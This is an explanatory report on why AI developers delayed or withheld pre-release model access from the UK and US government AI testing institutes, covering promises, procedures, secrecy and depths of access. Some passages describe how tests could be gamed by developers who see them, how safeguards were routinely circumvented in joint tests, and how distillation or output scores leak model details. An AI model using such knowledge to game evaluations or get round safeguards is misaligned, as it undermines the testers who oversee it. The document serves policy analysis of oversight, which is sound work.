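# Why AI developers delayed or withheld model access from government testers

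## What governments were promised, and how to judge a reason for refusing

Since 2023 a few governments have run their own safety tests on the most capable AI models. Before that, checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack was mostly left to the company that built it, which also had a commercial interest in releasing it. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, said they would work with government testers on new models before release. On several occasions developers then gave access late, gave less than the testers wanted, or gave none. The reasons given include that the testers' procedures were not ready, that access raised concerns about secrecy and legal risk, that testing by the company's home government was enough, that Washington had told the company to wait, and that the release date left no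 time. How far each reason excuses a developer depends partly on what the company had promised and what the testers had a right to demand.

### The testers and their powers

These disputes centre on two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government founded UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a task force it had set up earlier that year, and renamed it in February 2025. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

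Neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to hand over a model. In a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), described UK AISI's testing as "voluntary collaboration" with developers and said it had tested more than 30 models. A year later, testing still relied on voluntary agreements, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The American institute also works by agreement, and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that an institute in this position almost inevitably has to stay on good terms with the companies. A tester that complains publicly about one model may not get access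 to the next, so a tester's silence is weak evidence that it was satisfied.

The European Union chose to compel access. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, request access to do so, and fine providers that withhold it. But the Act does not require providers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so this power is no substitute for the pre-release access that the British and American institutes want.

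### What "access" can mean

Pre-deployment access means that an outside tester can use a model before customers or the public can. The level of access varies widely. At the most basic level, the tester types questions into a chat window or sends them through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. The model responds much as it would to a customer, with its refusals and filters in place. Deeper access adds a version without safeguards, so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards would hide, and internal material that no customer sees. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave UK AISI both for work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent: "helpful-only" variants of the models, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors their use. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who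 copies them has the model.

Britain first asked for the model weights. TIME reported that in the negotiations of summer 2023, the companies would not consider the request, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would soon ask for the same. Officials then found that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted to run. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

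Testing on a company's computers still allowed the company to watch, and some researchers worried that a company able to see the tests could adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed to type in no classified information. They would instead ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer from the quality of the answer how the model would do with a dangerous one.

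Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, told MPs a few days after it that governments should be able to test a model at least in every form in which the public will get it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the hearing as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). For a chatbot, testers need a chat window. If customers will be able to retrain the model on their own data, testers need to be able to do so too, and if the developer plans to publish the weights, testers need the full model. Clifford said there was agreement on this and that Britain was not "at this stage" asking for weights.

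The depth of access matters when a company and a government disagree about whether access was given. A developer can truthfully report that it gave access even if the testers got too little to answer their question. Withholding a model's weights does not by itself mean refusing testing. However, Irving told TIME that with the access his institute then had, some experiments could be done only inside the companies, and that the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them.

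### The wording of 2023

The earliest public promise came on 12 June 2023, when Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety work and research. He said the aim was to improve the way models are evaluated and to show the government more clearly what AI could offer and what dangers it posed.

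The "or" in that sentence makes the promise ambiguous. Early access suggests access before release, but a company could give priority access by putting British researchers at the head of the queue for a model already on sale. Sunak did not specify which models the promise covered, how long testers would have or how deeply they could test, and his wording did not require companies to wait for test results before release. TIME later reported that the chief executives of the three companies had agreed to prerelease access at a meeting in Downing Street in May, and that the government had negotiated the wording of the announcement with them but nobody had negotiated the technical details. A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant after Sunak had announced it. On the day of the speech, Ryan Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research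 at London Tech Week* that his publication had asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, with a general statement of support. A week later, The Next Web wrote in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share.

The second text is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a short chair's statement. It came out of a session of allied governments and AI companies that Sunak chaired at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023. The participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI within their countries" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They agreed that models should be tested both before and after deployment. In the statement, no company commits to submitting a model to UK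 AISI or anyone else.

The statement also divides the work by country. Governments accept a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", under local law, and in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that means the American government. Another clause preserves the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is used. Britain could appeal to that clause, but it gives no right of access. The commitments that sixteen companies made at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, also tend to favour home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes them on sharing detailed information with trusted actors, including the companies' "respective home governments", again "as appropriate".

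### Whether the companies had promised Britain anything

British politicians described the Bletchley outcome in much firmer terms than the statement contains. Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* called it a "historic agreement". Much of the press used similar terms. Axios ran the headline *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), and Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that the companies had accepted testing by the British government in a "legally non-binding deal".

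The executives' own written statements that day were milder. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each wrote that they looked forward to working with the institute, and Nick Clegg of Meta offered help developing benchmarks. None of them mentioned handing over a model before release.

The difference began to matter in April 2024, when Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI access before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the November commitments appeared to have fallen through. Some readers asked which commitments it meant. One suspected that the informal agreement was only the Bletchley session, which had produced no specific commitments. Another thought there had probably been an unwritten agreement, and concluded that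 the companies had broken its spirit without breaking any written term. That reader relied mainly on Sunak's speech and the government's press release, but also noted that the companies had not disputed the agreement when reporters asked them. The Ada Lovelace Institute was more careful in *Safety first?*, writing that three developers had failed to provide the access that UK AISI had "requested".

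Clifford's testimony is the best evidence that the companies made a promise. He told the committee that they had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing of their next generation of models for the most extreme risks, and that all nine companies at the session had signed up. (The statement lists ten because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately.) UK AISI also later referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley". But Clifford had helped to organise the summit and had reason to present it as a success. When an MP pressed him, he also said that the agreement was not binding and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The companies did not contradict the British account, but this is weaker evidence than the newsletter's reader supposed, since a firm negotiating with a government gains little by correcting its prime minister in public.

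The evidence fits a real but vague oral understanding better than it fits a firm pledge or pure invention by Downing Street. The companies were not all equally bound. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to the June wording, and giving no special access would have broken it on any natural reading. Whether giving access only after release would have broken it is arguable, because the wording included "priority". Meta had no part in the June announcement, so any claim that it broke a promise rests only on the Bletchley statement and British officials' recollections of the meeting.

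### Stated reasons, reported reasons and missing ones

A stated reason is one the developer gave on the record. A reported reason is one that unnamed sources, officials or journalists attributed to the developer. Stated reasons warrant doubt because companies choose them with an audience in mind. Reported reasons may be more candid, but they come from people with their own interests, and nobody can hold the company to them.

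Sometimes a developer gives no reason for withholding access. In a September 2026 letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic said it had limited its Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The most likely explanation, that the White House had asked for American testing first, came from anonymous sources.

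The public record is thin because the parties have deliberately kept the access agreements confidential. Clifford described them as very complex documents, full of commercial, intellectual-property and security sensitivities. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister, Narayan (2026), answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has access to. Even when UK AISI did test a model before launch, Google's Gemini Ultra, this became public only when three people told TIME, which published it in January 2025. The absence of an announcement therefore does not show that a company refused access.

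### Five tests for a reason

A reason is substantive if it would have delayed or prevented access even if the developer had wanted to give it. A reason is a pretext if the developer gave it in place of the actual reason. Nobody outside the companies can observe what they wanted, so outsiders have to distinguish the two using evidence they can sometimes see.

1. Did the developer give the reason before the decision or after it? An objection raised early gives the testers a chance to meet it. One that first appears when a journalist calls may have played no part in the decision, although the company may have raised it in private long before.

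2. Did the developer apply it alike to comparable testers? A company that cites secrecy to one institute and shows the same model, at the same depth, to another has some explaining to do. "Comparable" carries weight here, because testers differ in how well they protect secrets and in the law that governs them.

3. Did rival developers overcome the obstacle at the same time? If one did, the obstacle was not insuperable. It may still have been harder for a smaller company, or for one with no large office in the tester's country.

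4. Did access follow once the obstacle was gone? This comes closest to an experiment, and it is seldom clean, since governments, laws and models change in the meantime.

5. Would a smaller restriction have met the concern? If a company fears for its weights, it can offer an API. Refusing all access on that ground goes further than the ground supports.

The 2023 dispute over model weights shows how these tests apply. The companies objected during the negotiations, before any model was due for testing. They did not propose refusing all access, and a narrower restriction met their concern. UK AISI did later get access, testing Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The objection was therefore a substantive reason for withholding weights. But it is a poor explanation of why OpenAI and Anthropic gave no known pre-release access until well into 2024, because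 Britain had dropped its request for weights long before.

A reason can pass all five tests and still be convenient for the developer. Clifford told the committee that OpenAI would face very large commercial pressure to release its next model early, because every month spent on testing keeps the model from consumers. Every developer in a race has that motive, so a company that meets a genuine obstacle may be in no hurry to remove it. Whether the company proposed a fix, set a date or offered a narrower form of access is often better evidence than whether the obstacle existed.

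## The view that the testers' procedures were not ready

After Britain dropped its request for model weights, the developers' next complaint was about the tests. A company preparing to launch a model has to set a date, arrange computing capacity and finish its own safety work, and it can fit an outside test into that plan only if it knows roughly what the test involves. In early 2024, a developer that sent a new model to UK AISI could not know how long the institute would need, what its staff would look for, or what the British government would do with a bad result. The institute had no power to stop a launch, but a government warning that arrives a few days beforehand is hard to ignore. If the company launched anyway and the model later did harm, there would be a record that it had been warned. A developer could support government testing and still want the procedure settled before it gave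 access.

The institute was also new. In AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that Britain's technology department had one AI researcher when he joined the government in June 2023. By February 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers. It was the first body of its kind, so neither the institute nor the developers had an established practice to copy.

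### The companies' questions in February 2024

The Financial Times reported the complaint in early February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, attributing it to unnamed people close to the companies rather than to the companies themselves. Gale's (2024) summary of the newspaper's account, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, reports that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, and that they urged it to work faster. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* adds that they asked which tests the institute was running and how it would report back. Both summaries list Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had agreed to testing, but neither attributes the questions to a particular company. Google DeepMind said it was working with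 the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

The companies' own sources also told the Financial Times that no company was legally required to change or delay a product because of the tests. This slightly weakens the question about consequences, since a company that is free to ignore a result can plan its launch without knowing the result.

Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that his institute was now putting this into practice. A government spokesperson told the newspaper that testing had already begun and that the institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate". If the institute found risks, the government would expect developers to "take any relevant action ahead of launching". Neither Hogarth nor the spokesperson gave a timetable, and "relevant action" could mean anything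 from adding a filter to postponing the launch.

*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), which AISI published on 9 February, gave a fuller answer. The institute would examine chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, models that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. It would use automated question sets, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and studies of how much a model helps people compared with existing tools such as web search. Developers now knew what the tests would cover, but still not how long they would take. The terms were also awkward for a company's lawyers, because the institute did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate and accepted no responsibility for release decisions, while the government expected developers to act on the findings.

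Some of the vagueness was deliberate, because UK AISI kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. But an institute can keep its test questions secret and still publish a timetable, describe the format of its report, and tell the company whom to contact if a test finds something alarming. Most of the companies' reported requests in February were for this kind of procedural information.

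The timing also counts in the developers' favour. They raised the objection about two months before journalists asked why they had withheld models, while the institute could still address it. But neither summary describes a company refusing access until it had answers. The companies were asking for quicker and clearer tests, which is not the same as giving a reason for not taking part.

### Whether the institute could keep up

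Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty AI, a London company contracted to help the institute test models, raised a related worry in a Guardian interview that month. He feared that the institute would end up "red teaming everything", that is, having specialists attack or misuse every model to find its weaknesses. He expected a backlog to build up because the institute lacked the staff to test every model quickly enough, and he wanted it to set standards that other governments and companies could test against. Warner was describing a future danger, and he also said he had never seen anything in government move so fast. His company had a financial interest in both approaches, since it earned money from the institute's testing and might earn more if private firms did the work.

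Shortly after the interview, UK AISI acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to test every released model. This supports the developers less than it may seem, because the institute planned to choose models by their likely risk and focus on the most advanced ones, and the models at issue that spring were the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If capacity had been the obstacle, we would expect reports of a company offering a model and having to wait, but the press accounts of early 2024 describe no such offer.

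### Politico's report and the dispute over it

In April 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given UK AISI access to test them. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without letting the institute test them first. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the article, only Google DeepMind had given access before release.

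Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He also said that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. This is the clearest on-record version of the procedural objection from any developer in the dispute, but Clark did not say whether the difficulty lay in the engineering, the staff time, the legal terms or the institute's lack of preparation. Developers also gave other reasons. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to testing in one country after another, and other people at the companies mentioned secrecy and delay.

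Google DeepMind had dealt with the same institute even earlier. MSPoweruser, again citing the Financial Times account, reported that UK AISI was already testing Google's Gemini Ultra in February, so the test was public knowledge almost a year before TIME described it as previously unreported. The unfinished procedures therefore did not make access impossible. They may have been easier to accept for Google DeepMind, which is based in London and could resolve problems in person with officials in the same city.

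Politico's account is disputed, though on thin evidence. A commenter in an online forum wrote that people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately called the article "very wrong". According to the comment, Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release, and the insiders could say little more because unreleased models are secret. Second-hand claims from unnamed insiders normally carry little weight, but later events give this one some support. In May, Hogarth's progress report for AISI described "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing, with more news to follow, and in June Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute had tested beforehand. Preparations for that test may have begun by the time Politico's article appeared. However, the forum comment does not claim that the institute tested Claude 3 before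 its release. Most likely, Politico was right about the models already on sale and missed, or could not confirm, work on the ones coming next.

Other forum comments disputed that sharing a model is difficult. They concerned METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and had worked with Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic had said that it needed to provide a lot of scientific and engineering support for the collaboration. A commenter who appeared to have first-hand knowledge of the work gave more mundane reasons: Anthropic was rebuilding the system that ran its models, the testers needed a fast and reliable connection, and both organisations kept changing their contact people. Another commenter wrote that once a company has everything set up, sharing a model is "a button you click", as long as the company trusts the tester not to leak information or damage its reputation without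 good cause.

These are forum comments about a private tester, and no company has confirmed them. Still, one participant drew a distinction between deep and basic access that matters for interpreting Clark's remark. Anthropic may have meant that deep access and close support are hard to provide, which is plausible, but that would not explain why a developer gave no basic access either. A company that finds deep access and close support too burdensome can offer an ordinary API account for two weeks and leave the rest for the next model.

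### What a usable procedure has to settle

How much work a test requires depends on what the testers want, as UK AISI explained in its October 2024 blog post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Parts of the post read like answers to the questions the companies had asked in February.

The developer and the institute have to agree which version of the model the institute will test. UK AISI wanted the version that customers would get and also a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals. It also wanted to switch the safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers either wait for the final version and have little time, or start sooner and test something slightly different. UK AISI was considering doing most of its tests on a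 "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the final one, but it conceded that nobody had worked out how similar the two must be or how to check that the results apply to the final model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in May that this left government testers open to a "bait-and-switch". Small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a good result for one version may mean little for the version the public uses. Google found a workable, if imperfect, arrangement with outside testers, not including governments, that did not depend on their having a finished science of evaluation. According to its technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the testers had access to a fixed version for a number of weeks from February 2024, through a chat window and an API, and could turn the safety filters down or off. They checked in regularly with Google's teams.

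The companies had asked most directly about the length of the test. By October, UK AISI had an answer and was trying out three tiers of testing.

| Tier | What the testers do | When they do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | To spot possible problems quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on the safeguards, some expert red teaming | When the light tests suggest a relevant rise in dangerous ability | 1–2 weeks |
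| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | After a large jump in ability or worrying results from the standard tests | Several weeks |

A company can plan a launch around the light tests, but the escalation is harder to plan for, because the company learns that the testers want several more weeks only once the early results look bad. No tester could remove that uncertainty completely, since the time it takes to examine a danger depends on what the danger turns out to be. But the two sides can limit it by setting a deadline for each stage and agreeing what the testers will report if they run out of time. UK AISI also saved time by designing its experiments, having them reviewed and outlining its report before it received the model, so that it could start testing at once. Even so, it called the tiers a work in progress and an "ideal end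 state", so a developer could not treat the times as a guarantee.

Testing also takes up the developer's staff time. UK AISI asked for regular technical discussions, before and during the test, with the people who had the most experience evaluating the model. It also asked for the company's internal results to compare with its own. Those people are presumably busy in the weeks before a launch. The demand on their time may be the main burden of a government test, which would explain why Clark called testing very difficult while outsiders thought of it as clicking a button. Some staff may also have doubted that the test was worth their time. One forum commenter recalled someone at a leading developer saying that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. If that view was common, it would have made staff time harder to get.

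The developers' complaint holds up best on the reporting of findings. In October 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security. It had not settled how much of its method to reveal so that the developer could trust a result and fix the fault without learning the whole test. The two sides also lacked shared thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that would each trigger an agreed response. The companies had asked in February what would happen if the institute found a fault, and eight months later there was still no general answer. It is less clear how much this should have held them back, because the institute could not block a release whatever it found. Without an answer, developers risked an argument with the British government, and perhaps embarrassment.

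Retesting was the least developed part of the procedures. UK AISI listed changes after release that might call for a new test, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, or the ability to take in longer texts. It also noted that outsiders might discover new ways to draw out a model's abilities or get round its safeguards. It described responding to these developments as part of a "more sophisticated approach" than the one it was using. It did not say who would decide whether an update was major, or whether the company should hold the update back in the meantime. For a developer that changes its models often, a strict rule on retesting could be a greater burden than the original test.

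### Testing went ahead with the gaps still open

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet about two months after Clark called such testing very difficult, and four months before UK AISI published its list of unsolved problems. The institute still tested the model before launch, so access did not depend on having a general procedure. Anthropic and the institute probably agreed privately on enough terms to run one test, which Clark had said they were working on. This supports a generous reading of Anthropic's position, in which the obstacle was real and the company gave access after helping to remove it. It does not fully excuse the release of Claude 3, because a limited test would have been possible in March too.

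The same reading is possible for OpenAI, but the evidence is thinner. The company declined to comment in February, and the institute later tested its o1 model before release. Procedure explains Meta's case least well, because its executive's public objection was about jurisdiction. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published in November 2024, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. It did not name Meta, though the list was not meant to be complete.

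By then several gaps had narrowed. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year and could run several exercises at once. This addressed the concern about a backlog, at least for the most advanced models. In May it had made Inspect, its software for writing tests, freely available, and by November some leading developers were using it. They could now see how the institute built and scored its tests without seeing its confidential questions. An April agreement with the American institute allowed the two to test models jointly, which they did later that year, so a company did not have to go through the whole process twice.

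The testers had also become faster, as far as outsiders can tell. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI released its findings within six days, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute may have had the model for some time before the announcement, so the test may have taken longer than six days. Still, it was able to have results ready at about the time of a launch, which is what the developers had wanted in 2024.

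The legal terms remained unsettled. In November 2024 UK AISI wrote that the government's plan to give it a basis in law would provide developers with "long-term clarity" on how to work with it, which implies that they did not yet have it. The plan was still only a possibility in August 2026, when eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister defended the voluntary system and declined to rule out legislation. In October AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and hoped to work out good practice with them that might later inform formal standards.

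The developers do not seem to have been pressing for a law to clarify the testing procedures. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that they were promoting voluntary testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relations with the testing bodies. A company can consistently want a clear procedure without wanting to be legally bound by it, but if it prefers informal arrangements, it has less reason to complain about informal terms.

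A milder form of the complaint survived. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written after the American institute was renamed in June 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic repeated objections that the British and American institutes did not use the same tests. This claim should be treated with some caution, because Raconteur gives no source for it and gets the year of the British institute's founding wrong. The underlying problem is real enough, however. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers and testers adopt common names for levels of access and shared security controls, which would be unnecessary if they already had them. Raconteur also reports that both companies had submitted models for testing despite their objections.

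By 2026 the institute had agreements for pre-release access with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the think tank CEPA reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged the institute's work highly effective and saw its dependence on the companies' goodwill as the threat to its access. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be withholding new models from the institute. Officials and other sources said the White House had requested this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It would have been hard to blame unready procedures, since the institute had tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

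## The view that access would expose secrets and create legal risk

Even when a government tester had settled procedures, developers worried about what it might learn, lose or publish. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Training methods are almost as valuable and easier to take, since a tester can remember them. A government institute is also an obvious target for foreign spies, it tests competing companies' models, and courts and information laws can force it to release documents. A developer could therefore trust the individual testers and still doubt that the institute could keep a secret. A developer that believed its model was dangerous would have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to limit the number of copies.

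### Weights or an API

On 29 September, about a month before the Bletchley summit, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) summarized a Financial Times article reporting that British officials were negotiating with companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to examine the internal workings of their models. The developers were reluctant because access could disclose proprietary information or expose them to cyberattacks.

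An Anthropic spokesperson objected that sharing weights would have "significant security implications" and said the company was looking at "delivering the model via API" instead, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*. BeInCrypto's *UK Government Taps AI Firms for Access to Technology* adds that Anthropic was offering the access it gave its customers, and that Google DeepMind had not settled its terms. An unnamed person on the government's side defended the companies, saying they were "not being obstructive" and had "reasonable concerns" about what was "generally a tricky issue". The person added that the companies had no simple way to provide access, because the research questions were still open.

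Someone on the side asking for access called the developers' concerns reasonable, which counts in their favour. But officials also had a motive to be polite, since TIME later reported that they believed keeping the companies friendly mattered more than winning the argument. The government's own questions to the companies that autumn are better support for the objection. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers that the company sent on 5 October, covering nine areas of safety that the government had outlined, including how developers secured their model weights. Britain was asking companies how they protected their weights only a few months after it had asked for the weights, and an obvious protection is to make as few copies as possible.

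When the government accepted hosted models, it gave up the chance for testers to ask about classified subjects, such as nuclear secrets, and they had to use harmless substitutes. One question in Downing Street had been whether the models would move to government computers secure enough for such tests. Neither Information Age nor BeInCrypto reports whether Anthropic's API offer covered models that were not yet on sale. If it did not, Anthropic was offering the government something that any paying customer could already get.

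### What each depth of access exposes

In 2023 the developers worried about several kinds of exposure, which arise at different depths of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths. Black-box access covers only prompts and answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on chosen data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. The paper treats information about the model, such as documents and training data, separately, because a company can share a model without sharing this information, or share the information without the model.

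Testers could steal a model's weights directly if the developer copied the files to their computers or let them log in to the machines that hold them. RUSI consulted 39 experts for its May 2026 report on outside testers, and rated the risk of model theft as high for people who can read a model's internals and medium for people who can only send prompts. The medium rating mainly reflects distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a second model to imitate them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary API. But any customer can attempt distillation once a model is on sale, so it is a weak reason for refusing a government institute a few weeks' early access. A developer could also limit the number of prompts, although a tight limit would leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics.

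Grey-box access can reveal part of a model's design even if the weights stay private. A language model gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next, and it calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. An outsider who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list, which is the model's width. Researchers demonstrated this on commercial models in 2024. Testers want the scores because they can get more precise results with fewer prompts, so the developer's concern conflicts with a real need.

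A company's training methods are worth protecting because they would let a competitor do more with the same computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. It also notes that OpenAI gave competition as a reason for leaving GPT-4's architecture out of its technical report. A tester would learn about such methods mostly from documents, datasets and conversations with engineers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. This applies to UK AISI, which tests competing companies' models and, according to TIME, has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them may return to the industry.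 The concern justifies withholding documents, but a company can do that and still let the institute use the model.

Testers who can switch a model's safeguards on and off, or see how they respond, learn where they are weak. RUSI rated the risk of someone bypassing the safeguards as high even when people can only send prompts. However, finding these weaknesses is one purpose of the test, and attackers will start looking for them on launch day whether or not government testers looked first. The added risk comes from the testers' record of which prompts worked, which would help criminals if it leaked, and from any version of the model they hold without safeguards.

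**Launch plans and abilities.** A tester with any access before release learns that a model exists, roughly when it will launch and how good it is. A competitor that found out could bring its own launch forward. RUSI rated the risk of accidental exposure as high for test results, because they show what a company can do and where its work is heading. Limiting the depth of access does little to protect this information, because a tester can see through a chat window alone that a new model is better than the last one. A company can protect it only by limiting who knows. Developers already take the same risk with the private testers who try their models before launch.

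**Damaging findings.** Testers can also get embarrassing results using only prompts and answers. TIME reported that joint British and American tests of a version of Claude found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". A developer can fairly ask for time to fix a fault before anyone describes it in public, since a description might help attackers, but it has a much weaker claim to keep an accurate finding secret permanently.

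The table shows how far each exposure depends on the depth of access.

| What could get out | Prompts and answers | Partial view of the internals | Full internals or internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Only an imitation, through distillation | The model's width and other clues to its design | A direct copy, if a tester can reach the files |
| Training methods | Very little | Some clues | Yes |
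| Safeguard designs | Weak points, found by trial and error | How the filters respond | The full design |
| Launch plans and abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damaging findings | Yes | Yes | Yes, and probably more of them |

Only deep access raises concerns about theft of the weights and disclosure of training methods, the secrets whose loss would harm a developer most. Access through a chat window mostly reveals news about the product. Secrecy is therefore a weaker explanation for why companies had not given UK AISI new models in the spring of 2024. People at the companies mentioned it among their reasons, but Britain had already accepted hosted access by then.

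RUSI's ratings are rough expert judgements, and RUSI acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. The report covers private companies and independent researchers rather than government regulators. Google funded the work, but RUSI still concluded that the risks did not call for a blanket restriction on outside access. If the funding had led RUSI to exaggerate the dangers, it would probably have reached a conclusion less favourable to access.

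### How a developer could give access and keep its secrets

Hosted access keeps the model on the developer's own computers, which prevents direct copying, and it can give testers more than a chat window. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which a tester can request deeper work, such as further training or a reading of the model's internal activity. The developer's system does the work and returns the result. The developer has to build and maintain these tools, which takes engineers away from other work. Testers also lose privacy, because the developer can see what they do.

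Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem: testers need information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and the owner needs information that the testers want to keep private. Owners often want to protect training data, for example, but testers need it to judge whether a model has reasoned out an answer or is repeating something close to its training data. Owners, in turn, want proof that testers are keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch them, which reveals the questions they want to keep private.

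Testers have good reasons to hide those questions. A question becomes much less useful as a measure once it enters the training data, and some questions touch on national security. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

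The companies' 2023 promise to keep no logs looks generous, because RUSI recommends logging and reviewing test sessions to protect against model theft, and the developers gave up that protection for UK AISI. They probably thought British officials were unlikely to steal much through a chat interface. Britain had to take the promise on trust. Bucknall and colleagues know of no existing work on a cryptographic guarantee that an API's operator is keeping no logs.

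**Secure rooms.** A developer can invite testers to its own premises, where they use its machines and take no copies away. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions, including document rooms, escorts and background checks, and point out that inspectors in other industries routinely work this way. This allows deep access without the developer sending the weights anywhere. But the company has to find staff to supervise the visit, and British testers would often have to fly to California. They could also hardly use classified material in a company's building.

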